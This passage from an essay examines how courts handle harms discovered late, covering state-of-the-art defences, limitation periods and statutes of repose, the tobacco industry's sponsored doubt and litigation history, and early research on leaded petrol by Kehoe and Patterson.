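The federal appeal judges asked Florida's Supreme Court whether a maker's ignorance was a defence to a warranty claim under state law. The Florida court ruled five to two that it was not. Justice Drew wrote in *Green v. American Tobacco Company* (1963) that what the maker knew, or could have known, was "wholly irrelevant". The court had already held a shop liable for a bad can of sardines that it could not have inspected without opening. Drew saw no reasonable distinction between a danger hidden inside a tin and one that science could not yet detect. If ignorance were a defence, buyers would bear the risk of whatever later research revealed,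 and he thought the seller should bear it. In a later federal ruling in the same case, Judge Rives thanked the Florida justices for saving his court from "a serious error".

Green's family lost anyway. The federal judges ordered a new trial on whether cigarettes were reasonably fit for the public in general. The family's experts testified that about 10% of heavy smokers died of lung cancer after some twenty years. The company's experts replied that nobody knew what caused cancer, although the first jury had already found that smoking caused Green's. The second jury sided with the company in 1964. Three appeal judges reversed that result in 1968 by two votes to one, but the full Fifth Circuit restored it in *Mary Green, Appellant, v. the American Tobacco Company, Appellee* (1969). It adopted the dissenting judge's view that Lucky Strikes were not defective, because they were much like every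 other cigarette and contained nothing that should not have been there.

The family had proved causation and overcome the state-of-the-art defence, but eleven years after Green's death they had still received nothing. No individual smoker won a case in the four decades after the first suit in 1954, according to Engstrom and Rabin's *Pursuing Public Health Through Litigation* (2021).

The defence is fair to a company that looked for dangers and found none, because it could not have warned its customers or redesigned the product. It is much less fair if the company never looked, because its own inaction helped keep the danger unknown. A duty to test, like the one in the Lartigue instructions, partly meets this objection, but jurors must still guess what a test that nobody ran in 1940 would have found.

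### When the time to sue starts to run

A limitation period is the time a claimant has to file a claim. If it starts at exposure, it can end before a slow-developing disease produces any symptoms. Most states therefore have a discovery rule, which starts the period only when the claimant knows, or should know, of the injury and its likely cause.

In California, the limitation period starts once an injured person has reason to suspect the cause of the injury. She needs proof to win, so if scientists take longer than the limitation period to get from suspicion to proof, she has to sue before the evidence is ready.

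The California Supreme Court's *Grisham v. Philip Morris* (2007) dealt with what smokers should have known. Leslie Grisham started smoking as a young teenager in the early 1960s. She joined Nicotine Anonymous in 1993 and tried nicotine gum, but could not stop. A doctor diagnosed her with emphysema in March 2001, and she sued in March 2002. Philip Morris argued that the law should presume every smoker had known by 1988 that cigarettes were addictive and harmful. The Washington Legal Foundation (2007) argued in a brief that long-time smokers had known of their addiction for decades, or should have.

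The court refused to create a special presumption about smoking. It pointed out that California's legislature had repealed a law protecting cigarette makers partly because their misrepresentations had cast doubt on how well informed the public was. If a company fraudulently hides the grounds for a claim, the limitation period stops for as long as the claimant reasonably believes the company. But California has a general presumption that people know the wrongful cause of their injuries, and a claimant who sues late must give specific facts to rebut it.

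Grisham made two kinds of claim. The first was for the money she had spent on cigarettes because she was addicted. She had reason to suspect the addiction by 1993 or 1994, so the four-year period for that claim had ended before she sued. The second was for emphysema and gum disease. Those claims were in time because the period for them began only when she discovered, or should have discovered, the illnesses. Philip Morris wanted all the periods to start with the addiction, but the court objected that smokers would then have to sue over diseases they did not have and might never get.

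Four years later the same court heard the case of a smoker with three diseases. She learned that she had COPD, a chronic lung disease, in 1989, gum disease in the early 1990s, and lung cancer in 2003, according to Hinshaw's *Starting The Statute Of Limitations Clock In California Becomes More Difficult* (2011). The California Supreme Court held that a separate disease discovered later can have its own limitation period. Without such a rule, someone with a mild early illness could lose the right to sue over a later, fatal one.

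### Knowing about the trouble but not the defect

The social media cases are harder because parents and teachers saw children's difficulties as they happened. Breathitt County School District, in rural Kentucky, sued Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap in 2023, saying that their platforms encouraged compulsive use and that schools had borne the cost. Kentucky allows one year for negligence claims and five for public nuisance, which is unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public. The companies said the district had sued years too late. The district had installed a filter to block social media in 2016, and its superintendent testified that he had spent about a fifth of his working time in 2017 on social media concerns.

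On 9 February 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected this argument in the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Under Kentucky's discovery rule, the period starts when claimants know, or should know, that they have been injured and that the defendant's conduct may be the cause. The companies had to prove that the district sued too late. The judge said they had mistaken trouble over the content of posts for knowledge of the alleged design defects, such as weak parental controls, weak age checks and obstacles to deleting an account. The companies had offered no evidence that the district knew, or could have known, of those defects and the damage they did.

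The distinction follows from the claims, because earlier rulings had barred the district from suing over other people's posts. A school can know that pupils are fighting over videos without knowing how an app's design keeps them watching. But the companies' argument has some force. Anyone who has set up a child's account can see how easily the child can lie about her age, and a superintendent who spends a day a week on social media has good reason to ask why children can't stop using it. A judge applying California's suspicion test might have found the question harder to decide.

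### A deadline that ignores discovery

A statute of repose sets a final deadline for suing, usually counted from the defendant's last act, regardless of what the claimant knew. CTS Corporation made electronics at a plant in North Carolina from 1959 to 1985 and sold the land in 1987. In 2009 the federal environmental agency told people living on and beside the site that their groundwater was contaminated, and they sued in 2011 (National Law Review, *Supreme Court Decides CTS Corp. v. Waldburger Evaluating Whether CERCLA Precludes State-Law*). North Carolina's ten-year statute of repose, counted from the sale, had run out in 1997, twelve years before the residents learned of the contamination.

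The owners relied on the federal Superfund law on hazardous waste, which imposes a discovery rule on state limitation periods. The US Supreme Court ruled seven to two that this rule does not extend to statutes of repose, as Arnold & Porter's *U.S. Supreme Court Holds that CERCLA Does Not Preempt State Statutes* (2014) explains. Justice Ginsburg wrote in dissent that the decision gave polluters "an incentive to conceal the hazards" until the deadline passed (quoted in Howe's *Quick take*, 2014). Only five states then had statutes of repose that limited environmental claims, according to JD Supra, but a polluter in one of them could avoid liability just because the contamination stayed hidden long enough.

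### One illness under each rule

Suppose a mechanic bought and used a solvent in 1980. In 2005 his doctor diagnosed kidney cancer and mentioned that some researchers suspected the solvent of causing it. Researchers disagreed until 2012, when a large study showed that the solvent can cause the disease. In this example, the limitation period is two years and the statute of repose is ten.

| Rule | Last year to sue | Result |
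|---|---:|---|
| Limitation from exposure | 1982 | Too late 23 years before the diagnosis |
| Limitation from reason to suspect the cause | 2007 | In time, but the science is still disputed |
| Limitation from scientific proof | 2014 | In time, with good evidence |
| Repose from the sale | 1990 | Too late 15 years before the diagnosis |

The 2014 deadline would suit the mechanic best, but neither California nor Kentucky delays the deadline until there is proof. If he sues in 2007, the judge may exclude his experts, and he ordinarily cannot sue again in 2012. He could ask the judge to pause the case or ask the company to extend the deadline, but a company that expects to win now has little reason to agree.

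Even a timely claim may fail because of what people knew in 1980. The 2012 study helps the mechanic prove causation, but the company can argue that it could not have known in 1980 about a danger that scientists did not establish until 2012. Under the rule in *Lartigue*, that argument could defeat his claim. Under Florida's 1963 answer, the company's ignorance would not matter to a warranty claim, though he would still have to prove that the solvent was unfit for use.

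### "Nobody knew" and "everyone knew"

The companies in *Lartigue* denied that smoking had caused the cancer, and relied on the limits of medical knowledge. They also pleaded assumption of risk, meaning that Lartigue had knowingly accepted the danger. There was some evidence for this, since his doctors were telling him not to smoke by 1934. Henderson and Twerski (2010), in *Reaching Equilibrium in Tobacco Litigation*, describe the same two obstacles for other early claimants: it was unclear that the makers had been negligent in failing to discover the dangers in the 1930s and 1940s, and so many people suspected smoking was harmful that smokers seemed to have themselves to blame. A law firm representing tobacco companies supported the article.

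A defendant may plead alternative defences, and a cigarette maker can consistently say that nobody could have known of the danger in 1940 and that everyone knew of it by 1988. Both defences can also be true if they concern different dangers. Lartigue had a chronic cough and sore throat, and a doctor who told him in 1934 to give up cigarettes may not have had cancer in mind. But this argument harms the company's case as much as it helps, because a man who accepted the risk of a cough did not necessarily accept the risk of cancer.

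The two arguments are harder to defend on the grounds that they concern different people, because a manufacturer with chemists and medical advisers can hardly claim that it could not have known what its ordinary customers should have known at the same time.

The law can, however, apply different standards to the two sides. In California, a company may have no duty to warn of a risk that only a minority of scientists accept, while a claimant's time limit for suing can start to run once she has reason to suspect that risk. In 2006 the solvent maker could therefore truthfully say both that scientists did not generally accept the danger and that the mechanic had good reason to suspect it. A fairer rule would use the same standard for both, so that if a few worrying studies were enough to start the claimant's time limit, they would also be enough to require a warning from the manufacturer.

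### The case for time limits

Limitation periods encourage people to pursue their claims promptly, while statutes of repose end defendants' liability after a time the legislature chooses, as Justia's *CTS Corp. v. Waldburger* (2014) explains. Old claims are also hard to try fairly. By 2012, the manager who ran the solvent plant in 1980 may be dead, the company may have thrown away its sales records, and the mechanic may not remember how often he opened a window.

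The argument that deadlines preserve evidence is stronger for specific causation than for general causation. Evidence of one person's exposure disappears with time, but evidence that a chemical can cause cancer often improves as researchers study more patients and follow them for longer. A short deadline helps preserve the evidence of exposure but leaves less time for research on the chemical.

Insurers have a separate complaint about open-ended liability. An insurer that covered the solvent maker in 1980 had to set a premium without knowing what scientists would discover by 2012. If claims can arrive for ever, it must hold money back indefinitely or charge for risks it cannot estimate. A final deadline lets it close its books, but leaves the cost of the illness with the mechanic, who was even less able to insure against a danger nobody had told him about.

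Legislatures can reduce the conflict by allowing more time for claims over diseases that develop slowly, as the European Union does, or by suspending the deadline when a company has concealed the danger. California also provides that media reports about toxic contamination do not, by themselves, give people enough notice to start the limitation period. An exception for concealment is the most attractive of these measures because it takes away the reward for hiding evidence. But claimants often need the company's own files to prove concealment, and they normally get those files only after suing.

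## Tobacco: doubt sponsored by the producers

Cigarette companies told judges in *Lartigue* and *Green* that nobody could have known of the danger, while also paying for research and advertising that kept it in dispute. Many independent scientists had doubts at first too, but the companies went on disputing the danger for decades after most of those scientists were convinced of it.

### The evidence from 1950 to 1964

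Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Some doctors put this down to better diagnosis, while others suspected car exhaust, road tar or tobacco. Doll and Hill's *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (1950) tested these ideas with a case-control study, which compares the past habits of people who have a disease with those of people who do not. (This was the Hill whose nine considerations expert witnesses still use.) Interviewers questioned 709 lung cancer patients in London hospitals and, for each one, a patient of the same sex and similar age who did not have cancer.

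Only 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 men without cancer. The odds that a man smoked were 647 to 2, or about 324 to 1, for those with lung cancer and 622 to 27, or about 23 to 1, for the others. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 14, which for a rare disease is close to the relative risk. Under the formula courts later used, a relative risk of 14 means a 93% probability that smoking caused a given smoker's lung cancer. But readers in 1950 did not see that figure because, as Thun points out in *When truth is unwelcome*, statisticians had not yet worked out how to use odds ratios in this way.

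Doll and Hill also checked whether their interviewers had pressed the cancer patients harder about smoking. The interviewers had wrongly believed that 209 patients had lung cancer. Biased interviewers would have recorded those patients as heavy smokers, but their recorded habits matched those of the other patients without the disease. Patients who inhaled seemed to run no more risk than those who did not, a result Doll and Hill reported but could not explain.

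In the United States, medical student Ernst Wynder and surgeon Evarts Graham had published a similar study a few months earlier. Among 605 men with the most common types of lung cancer, 1.3% were non-smokers, compared with an estimated 14.6% of other male hospital patients of similar ages. Graham was a heavy smoker who had doubted that the study was worth doing. He quit smoking in 1951 and died of lung cancer in 1957.

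Most doctors and scientists were slow to accept these results, and the companies had little influence on this at first. Thun explains that most of them smoked and were new to the case-control method. Their doubts led to better research. Doll and Hill recruited 40,701 British doctors, recorded how much they smoked and then tracked who died. This removed the worry that sick people misremember their habits. After four and a half years, the yearly death rate from lung cancer among the older men was 7 per 100,000 for non-smokers and 166 for heavy smokers.

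The statistician R. A. Fisher still objected. He suggested in the late 1950s that a gene might both incline people to smoke and give them lung cancer, and he made much of the result on inhaling. Fisher smoked a pipe and was a paid adviser to the tobacco manufacturers, but he seems to have believed what he wrote. Jerome Cornfield and five co-authors answered him in 1959 with a piece of algebra. Suppose smoking is harmless, a share *p*₁ of smokers and a smaller share *p*₀ of non-smokers carry the gene, and the gene multiplies the risk of cancer by *g*. Then:

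**Relative risk = [1 + *p*₁(*g* − 1)] / [1 + *p*₀(*g* − 1)]**

However strongly the gene affected risk, it could explain a ninefold risk among smokers only if it were at least nine times as common among them as among non-smokers. If 10% of non-smokers carried it, at least 90% of smokers would have to carry it, and nobody had found such a gene.

The US Surgeon General then appointed a committee to settle the matter, and let the tobacco industry veto candidates for it. The committee concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men in *Smoking and Health*, which the Public Health Service published in January 1964. According to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, the committee had 25 case-control studies, with a combined odds ratio of 5.4, and seven studies that followed people over time, in which smokers died of lung cancer at 10.8 times the rate of non-smokers. The committee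 rejected two American Tobacco Company studies that had found no extra deaths. The company had compared its workers with the general public, which includes people too ill to work, and had not recorded which workers smoked.

### The companies' answer

In December 1953, after newspapers reported that cigarette tar caused tumours on the skin of mice, tobacco executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. On 4 January 1954 the companies announced a Tobacco Industry Research Committee (TIRC) in a full-page advertisement, *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers*, which ran in 448 newspapers and reached about 43 million people.

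The companies said there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of lung cancer. They discussed the mouse experiments at some length but gave the studies of people only two sentences, about disputed statistics. They said they believed their products were not injurious, called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business", and promised to pay for research under a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity".

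Much of this was defensible in January 1954. Scientists did disagree, and the large studies that followed people over time had not yet produced results. The promises mattered more, because the companies were asking smokers to wait for research that they themselves would fund. Engstrom and Rabin report that American cigarette consumption fell in 1953 and 1954 and then rose to a peak in 1964. Filter cigarettes, which the companies sold as an answer to the health scare, contributed to the rise, and the advertisement may have too.

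The committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, did fund a lot of research. In Philip Morris USA's *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005), the companies say it gave more than $300 million in grants over 45 years to nearly 1,200 scientists, who produced at least 6,400 publications. The companies also say that outside scientists chose the projects and that grant holders could publish whatever they found. Some grant holders reported links between smoking and disease, and later Surgeons General cited their work.

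Those facts do not settle whether the research was impartial. A biologist can use tobacco money to do excellent work on the heredity of cancer without ever studying whether cigarettes cause it. Sheldon Sommers, the council's scientific director in the 1980s, testified that relevance to smoking was not the main factor in rating applications. In 1978, when the council's lawyers advised against funding a study of nicotine and the nervous system, he suggested renaming the body the "Council for Legally Permitted Tobacco Research". The council funded the study two months later, but lawyers had been vetting the science. From 1966 to 1990 the council also ran separate "Special Projects", and the companies acknowledge that they paid for these with lawsuits and regulation in mind.

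Microbiological Associates, one of the council's contractors, exposed mice to smoke. In 1979 Thomas Osdene, a scientist at Philip Morris, complained in a memo that the programme's "main mission seems to be to prove that smoking causes cancer". The council turned down a third long study the following year. The companies reply that the government offered no evidence that the council's advisers received the memo, and that the advisers had a good reason to stop, because the first study had failed to produce lung cancer and the second looked unlikely to. They also point out that the contractor's scientists later reported, in a paper the council funded, that smoke was weakly carcinogenic in mouse lungs.

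### What the companies wrote in private

The tobacco industry publicly called it an open question whether smoking causes cancer until well into the 1980s, though some of its own scientists had concluded much earlier that the evidence pointed to smoking. In February 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the published research for the company and concluded that it tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. His colleague Alan Rodgman wrote in 1962 that the evidence against cigarettes was "overwhelming" and the evidence in their favor "scant".

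The most famous document is a 1969 proposal from Brown & Williamson, the maker of Kool cigarettes, in which the author wrote "doubt is our product". Philip Morris USA and its co-defendants complain that critics quote this phrase out of context, since the author also wrote "truth is our message" and urged the company to stick to well-documented facts. But the author valued truth because it could "sustain a controversy". A company can mislead people with true statements by choosing only those that make a settled question look open.

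In 1972, Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body, described a strategy that had protected the industry for nearly twenty years in lawsuits, politics and public opinion. Part of it was "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

### Three waves of lawsuits

Ira Lowe, a factory worker with lung cancer, sued R.J. Reynolds in St Louis on 10 March 1954, nine weeks after the advertisement, and later dropped the case. His suit was the first in a wave that lasted until about 1973. A second wave ran from 1983 to 1992. Estimates of the number of suits in those four decades range from about 275 to 813, and no smoker collected anything. The third wave began in 1994.

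The tobacco companies never settled. Under a 1977 industry memo, lawyers were to treat every case as a possible precedent and "refuse to settle any case for any amount". Each smoker who sued therefore had to pay for experts on cancer, epidemiology and advertising, as well as a trial and appeals. One industry lawyer, borrowing from General Patton, wrote that Reynolds had won not by spending all its own money but by "making that other son-of-a-bitch spend all of his". Engstrom and Rabin describe company lawyers questioning smokers' childhood friends, former spouses and neighbours under oath. The companies also obtained secrecy orders that stopped smokers' lawyers, who mostly worked alone, from sharing the documents they found.

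Rose Cipollone of New Jersey sued three cigarette companies in 1983 and died of lung cancer the next year. The companies' lawyers had questioned her for four days, partly about whether she bit her fingernails. In 1988 a jury awarded her husband $400,000 because Liggett had broken promises about safety in its early advertisements. It was the first such award against a cigarette maker. But the jury rejected the family's claims of fraud and conspiracy. On the failure-to-warn claim, it assigned 80% of the blame to Rose Cipollone, so under state law the family received no money for that claim.

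An appeal court threw out the award, and the case reached the US Supreme Court on a different issue. Federal laws of 1965 and 1969 required warnings on cigarette packets (Rabin, 2008, *Tobacco Control Strategies*). The companies argued that these laws pre-empted, or displaced, lawsuits under state law. In 1992 the Court largely agreed about claims that the companies should have given stronger warnings in their advertising after 1969, but it allowed claims over deliberate falsehoods and broken promises. The family could have had a new trial but dropped the case that November, after their lawyers had spent more than $500,000.

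### How much of this was due to doubt?

Several juries accepted that smoking had caused the cancer and the smoker still lost, so sponsored doubt does not explain all forty years of the industry's victories. Edwin Green's family lost this way, as already described. So did Otto Pritchard, a Pittsburgh carpenter who sued Liggett in 1954. In 1962 a jury found that smoking had caused his cancer but that he had accepted the risk. He won an appeal, then gave up before a third trial.

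Product defect law was also against smokers. In 1965 the American Law Institute, which writes the Restatements, declared that "good tobacco is not unreasonably dangerous" merely because smoking may be harmful. Henderson and Twerski argue that the second wave died largely because of the 1992 ruling and because judges would not hold companies liable for dangers that no maker could remove from the product. Neither obstacle depended on scientific doubt.

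Later trials in Florida come close to testing how smokers fare in court once the science is no longer in doubt. In 2006, the state's Supreme Court threw out a $145 billion award to a class of smokers in the *Engle* case but kept the first jury's findings that smoking causes certain diseases, that nicotine is addictive and that the companies had concealed information. Class members could use those findings in their own suits. By July 2019, Engstrom and Rabin report, smokers had won 102 of these trials, the companies had won 102 and 54 had ended in mistrials. Smokers who no longer had to prove general causation therefore still lost half of the verdicts, mostly over their own choices or what had caused their own illness. Winning half was still far better than winning none, and these smokers had the benefit of the findings about concealment as well as those about science.

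Doubt probably protected the companies more in combination with their other defences than by itself. It made each case more expensive, because a smoker had to prove again what the Surgeon General's committee had concluded in 1964. It also kept people smoking, and the companies' lawyers could blame a smoker in 1985 for continuing to smoke, even if the companies' statements had reassured her in 1970.

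### Leaks, states and the 1998 settlement

After the 1992 ruling, smokers could still sue for fraud, but fraud was hard to prove without the companies' files. Those files began to leak in 1993 and 1994. The best-known source was Merrell Williams, a Kentucky paralegal who had copied thousands of pages while working for Brown & Williamson's lawyers. The files showed that the companies had known more about nicotine and disease than they admitted.

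About sixty law firms contributed $100,000 each and filed *Castano*, a class action for some 90 million smokers. The suit concerned addiction rather than cancer, so the lawyers did not have to prove what had caused anyone's tumour. A federal appeals court broke up the class in 1996 because state laws differed too much.

In May 1994 Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, sued the tobacco companies for the money that the state had spent on treating poor smokers. His suit was better protected against the companies' old defences. They could not blame the plaintiff for choosing to smoke, and the state had the money and lawyers to sustain a long case. It also accused the companies of deceiving the public rather than of selling a defective product. The legal theory was untested and might well have failed on appeal, but most other states had copied it by 1997. Once judges refused to dismiss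 these suits, the states could demand internal documents. These revealed research meant to mislead the public and plans to recruit teenagers as "replacement" smokers.

Liggett, which had about 2% of the market, was the first to break with the other companies, agreeing in March 1997 to hand over documents and a share of its profits. That July the four big companies settled with Mississippi just before trial, then with Florida, Texas and Minnesota over the next ten months. Those four states were to receive about $40 billion over 25 years. In November 1998 the other 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement for $206 billion, the largest civil settlement in American history. The companies also agreed to stop advertising on billboards, close the Council for Tobacco Research and the Tobacco Institute, and put their documents online.

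The payments went to the states, which could spend them as they liked, and none went to sick smokers as compensation. The companies passed much of the cost on to smokers by raising cigarette prices. The arrangement's main merit is that higher prices discourage smoking. Rabin gives lawsuits only limited credit for the fall in adult smoking from 42% in 1965 to 21% in 2005, and thinks public information, smoking bans and taxes did more.

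### The racketeering case

In 1999 the federal government sued the tobacco companies under RICO, a law against organised crime that also allows civil suits. It had to prove that they had worked together in an "enterprise" and carried out a scheme to defraud the public by mail or broadcast. On 17 August 2006, after a nine-month trial, Judge Kessler ruled for the government in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006). She found that the companies had known smoking caused disease while publicly calling this an open controversy. The Department of Justice's *Proof Brief for the United States of America*, written for the appeal, lists her related findings that the companies had promoted biased science, deceptively attacked the Surgeon General's conclusions, and misled people about addiction, "light" cigarettes, second-hand smoke and marketing to the young.

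Philip Morris USA and the other companies argued that their denial that smoking causes disease was an honest opinion. Their case was strongest for the years before 1964. The government's own historian, Allan Brandt, agreed under cross-examination that scientists with no ties to the industry were still debating causation then. Lewis Robbins, who led the Public Health Service's work on cancer control, wrote in 1961 that there was "no proof", because he wanted experimental evidence as well as statistics. For 1964 to 1984, the companies said they had merely disagreed with a new consensus, and that disagreement is not fraud. After 1984 they said little in public beyond calling smoking a "risk factor". By the time of the trial, they all accepted that smoking causes disease.

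The companies also argued that fraud requires intent, so the government had to show that the particular people who said "not proven" did not believe it, whatever the companies' chemists privately thought. This argument has force because people in large companies disagree. But if it always succeeded, a company could avoid liability by keeping its scientists from talking to its press office. Kessler inferred intent from the whole pattern of conduct, and in 2009 the federal appeal court in Washington upheld her main findings. The judges thought the evidence allowed her to conclude that executives responsible for the statements knew they were false, and held that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect fraud. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010.

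The remedies were modest. The government had first wanted to recover about $289 billion in medical costs, but in 2005 the appeal court ruled that this part of RICO allows only orders that prevent future violations, so the companies did not have to give up past profits. Kessler banned words such as "light" and "low tar" and ordered the companies to publish corrections and keep their documents open. The companies fought over the wording for years, and in 2015 the appeal court struck out a sentence saying that they had deliberately deceived the public, because it concerned past conduct. The corrections appeared in newspapers and on television in November 2017, eleven years after the judgment.

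In the early lawsuits, scientific controversy protected the tobacco companies because the smoker had the burden of proof. In Kessler's court, promoting that controversy was itself the offence. The government had to prove what the companies knew and what they told the public, not what had made any individual ill, so every advertisement and press release calling the question open became evidence against them. This route works only when someone can obtain the private documents, and in this case it brought no money to the people who had been deceived.

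### Manufactured doubt as a general theory

*Doubt Is Their Product* (2008) helped turn the tobacco story into an account of how industries in general resist regulation. David Michaels, an epidemiologist who later ran the federal workplace safety agency, took the book's title from the Brown & Williamson memo. He describes consulting firms that reanalyse unwelcome studies for makers of asbestos, chromium and other hazardous products. A consultant can make a risk disappear from the results by changing who counts as exposed or by splitting the workers into groups too small to show an effect. The client can then tell a regulator or judge that the science is disputed.

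In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway follow a few prominent American physicists from one dispute to another. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, helped R.J. Reynolds distribute $45 million for medical research and later disputed the evidence on global warming. Oreskes and Conway think he and his allies cared less about money than about free markets, and attacked the science because it seemed to justify regulation.

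Critics object that the theory can explain too much. Almost any scientific dispute about a product includes someone with industry funding, an appeal for more research and a complaint about weak statistics. If those are signs of manufactured doubt, then Merrell Dow was manufacturing doubt when it correctly defended Bendectin. The philosophers Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann argue in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018) that nobody has a reliable test for separating bad-faith dissent from useful dissent, and that attempts to suppress bad-faith dissent may frighten off honest critics. They add that people often oppose a regulation because of their values, and would still oppose it if the science were settled.

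The objection is right that a scientific argument should be judged on its merits, whoever funds it. Fisher took the industry's money and was wrong, but Cornfield and his co-authors produced a better argument because they had to answer him. A court that had dismissed Fisher as a hired sceptic would have learned nothing about genes and smoking. The objection weakens the case against the cigarette companies much less, because that case depends on the gap between what Teague, Rodgman and Panzer wrote and what their employers told smokers, not on who paid whom or how their arguments sounded. Where no such documents exist, a claim that a company manufactured doubt is a suspicion, and the right response is to check the company's studies.

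### The four dates

| Event | Smoking and lung cancer |
|---|---|
| First credible public warning | 1950 |
| First internal knowledge | 1953 at the latest |
| First lawsuit | 1954 |
| First lasting payment | 1997 to states, 2001 to a smoker |

The first warning could be dated to 1939 instead of 1950. That year a German doctor, Franz Müller, reported that lung cancer patients smoked more than healthy men, but he had only 86 patients, and Doll and Hill did not consider studies of that size conclusive. Grady Carter, a retired air traffic controller in Florida, won a jury verdict against Brown & Williamson in 1996, and the company paid him about $1.1 million in 2001, after its appeals ran out. He was the first person to keep an award for harm from tobacco, 51 years after the 1950 warning and 47 years after Lowe sued.

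The first three dates fall within four years, and the public warning came before the earliest of these internal documents. Teague was summarising studies that anyone could read in a medical library. For the next forty years, the companies mainly hid the fact that their own scientists found those studies convincing.

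## Leaded fuel: research controlled by the producers

For about forty years, the makers of leaded petrol paid for most of the research on their own product, so unlike the cigarette companies, they seldom had to answer studies by scientists they did not pay. Nobody doubted that lead was poisonous in large doses. The dispute was over whether the small amounts in car exhaust could harm people who breathed them every day, and the doctor who had nearly all the data on that question worked for the industry.

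### The deaths of 1924 and the 1925 conference

In 1921 engineers at General Motors found that tetraethyl lead stopped car engines from knocking, which allowed more efficient designs. Petrol containing it went on sale in 1923 under the name Ethyl, without the word "lead" on the label. Thomas Midgley, one of the engineers, had to go to Miami to recover from lead poisoning. LibreTexts' *Tetraethyllead* quotes a letter he wrote there, calling it "almost impossible" for the additive to poison the public and worrying about laws inspired by "fanatical health cranks".

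Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, counts 13 to 15 deaths among men who made the additive at three plants in New Jersey and Ohio, and more than 300 who became psychotic. Workers called their plant "The House of Butterflies" because the sick men tried to brush imaginary insects off their arms. The deaths became a public scandal in 1924. *Ethyl lead gas history* describes a Standard Oil worker named Leslie. His relatives learned that he had been living in an institution only when he died in 1964, and they did not find out about the refinery accident until 2005.

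The companies suspended sales in May 1925, and the US Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, held a conference on 20 May. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) describes it in detail. Yandell Henderson of Yale, Alice Hamilton of Harvard and other health experts warned that exhaust would expose the whole population to lead. They had little evidence about the public, since the fuel had been on sale for only two years. Most of the data came from the companies or from government studies they had sponsored.

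Robert Kehoe, a young doctor whom General Motors had hired the year before to investigate its plant, answered them. He promised that the companies would stop selling leaded petrol at once if anyone showed "an actual hazard", but said that something so useful should not be "thrown into the discard on the basis of opinion". Historians call this the Kehoe rule, under which leaded fuel counted as safe until someone proved it was not. The medical director of a New York hospital proposed instead that the fuel stay off the market until someone showed conclusively that it was not poisonous.

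The hospital director was asking for proof that no hazard existed, which no company could have supplied. Kehoe's rule was close to the default in court, and it was a respectable position in 1925. But nobody could enforce his promise, and the rule protected the public only if someone independent looked for the hazard.

The conference asked for a committee of seven experts, funded only with public money. In January 1926 the committee reported "no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded fuel, but it warned that wider use over a longer time might cause chronic disease in susceptible people, and it said that research must continue. The Public Health Service declined to fund that research and, on Kehoe's advice, left it to "the industry most concerned". Sales resumed that June, and by 1985 American drivers had burned more than six million tons of lead.

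### "Normal" lead and a safe threshold

The industry built Kehoe a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati and paid all of his salary except one dollar a year, which came from the university. He was also Ethyl's medical director. In 1966 he told a Senate subcommittee that his laboratory had done most of the research on lead in the general population, and that the makers and distributors of the additives had paid for it. He also testified for the defence in lead-poisoning suits, including one against the mining company Anaconda in 1938, according to a document in ToxicDocs, an archive of industry papers.

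Kehoe claimed that lead was a normal part of the human body. He had found it in workers at the Dayton plant who did not handle the additive, and he considered their levels natural. When critics objected that the whole plant was contaminated, he went to a farming village in Mexico and found lead in the people there. The villagers ate from pottery that contained lead, but he dismissed the pottery as the source.

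Kehoe also claimed that lead did no harm below a threshold. After experiments on volunteers, he put the safe level in air at about 100 micrograms per cubic metre. City air in the 1960s contained a little over 1 microgram per cubic metre, about a hundredth of that level. He said young children did not get lead poisoning with less than 80 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood.

None of this had to be dishonest. The air and chemicals in other laboratories also contained enough lead to make their measurements unreliable. But Kehoe defined lead poisoning by its obvious symptoms, so his threshold could show only the level at which those symptoms began. Another laboratory might have looked for milder damage, but hardly any had the money to do so.

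### Patterson's measurements

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, began studying lead pollution by accident while measuring isotopes to work out the age of the Earth. Stray lead kept getting into his samples, so he built a laboratory with filtered air and purified chemicals. Once he could keep the contamination out, he could tell how much lead was natural and how much people had added.

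According to Caltech, Patterson estimated in a 1965 paper that Americans carried as much as 100 times the lead of their preindustrial ancestors, which he called "severe chronic lead insult". He put the natural level of lead in air at 0.0005 micrograms per cubic metre. The city air that Kehoe considered a hundred times cleaner than necessary therefore held about 2,000 times the natural amount. Patterson said Kehoe's "normal" levels were merely typical.

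These measurements disproved the claim that the lead in people's bodies was natural, but they did not show that it had made anyone ill. Patterson argued that harm increases gradually with the dose rather than beginning at a threshold. That was a reasonable inference, but it still needed a study of people.

Kehoe reviewed Patterson's paper for the journal and recommended publishing it so that readers could see how "woefully ignorant" Patterson was. In a 1992 letter to Needleman, Patterson said that visitors from Ethyl had tried to buy him with research money. He told them that scientists would one day show their product was poisoning people. Afterwards he lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute, and some of his university's trustees tried to get him fired. The timing is suspicious but does not prove that Ethyl was responsible.

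When the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) paid for an expert report on airborne lead, the National Academy of Sciences left Patterson off the committee. Kehoe was a consultant, and a DuPont scientist wrote two of the important sections. The 1972 report found no conclusive evidence that air with less than 2 micrograms of lead per cubic metre added to the lead in people's blood. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, an account by people who drafted EPA's lead rule, explains that the agency did not rely on the report because so many contributors had ties to the industry.

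### Needleman's tooth-lead study

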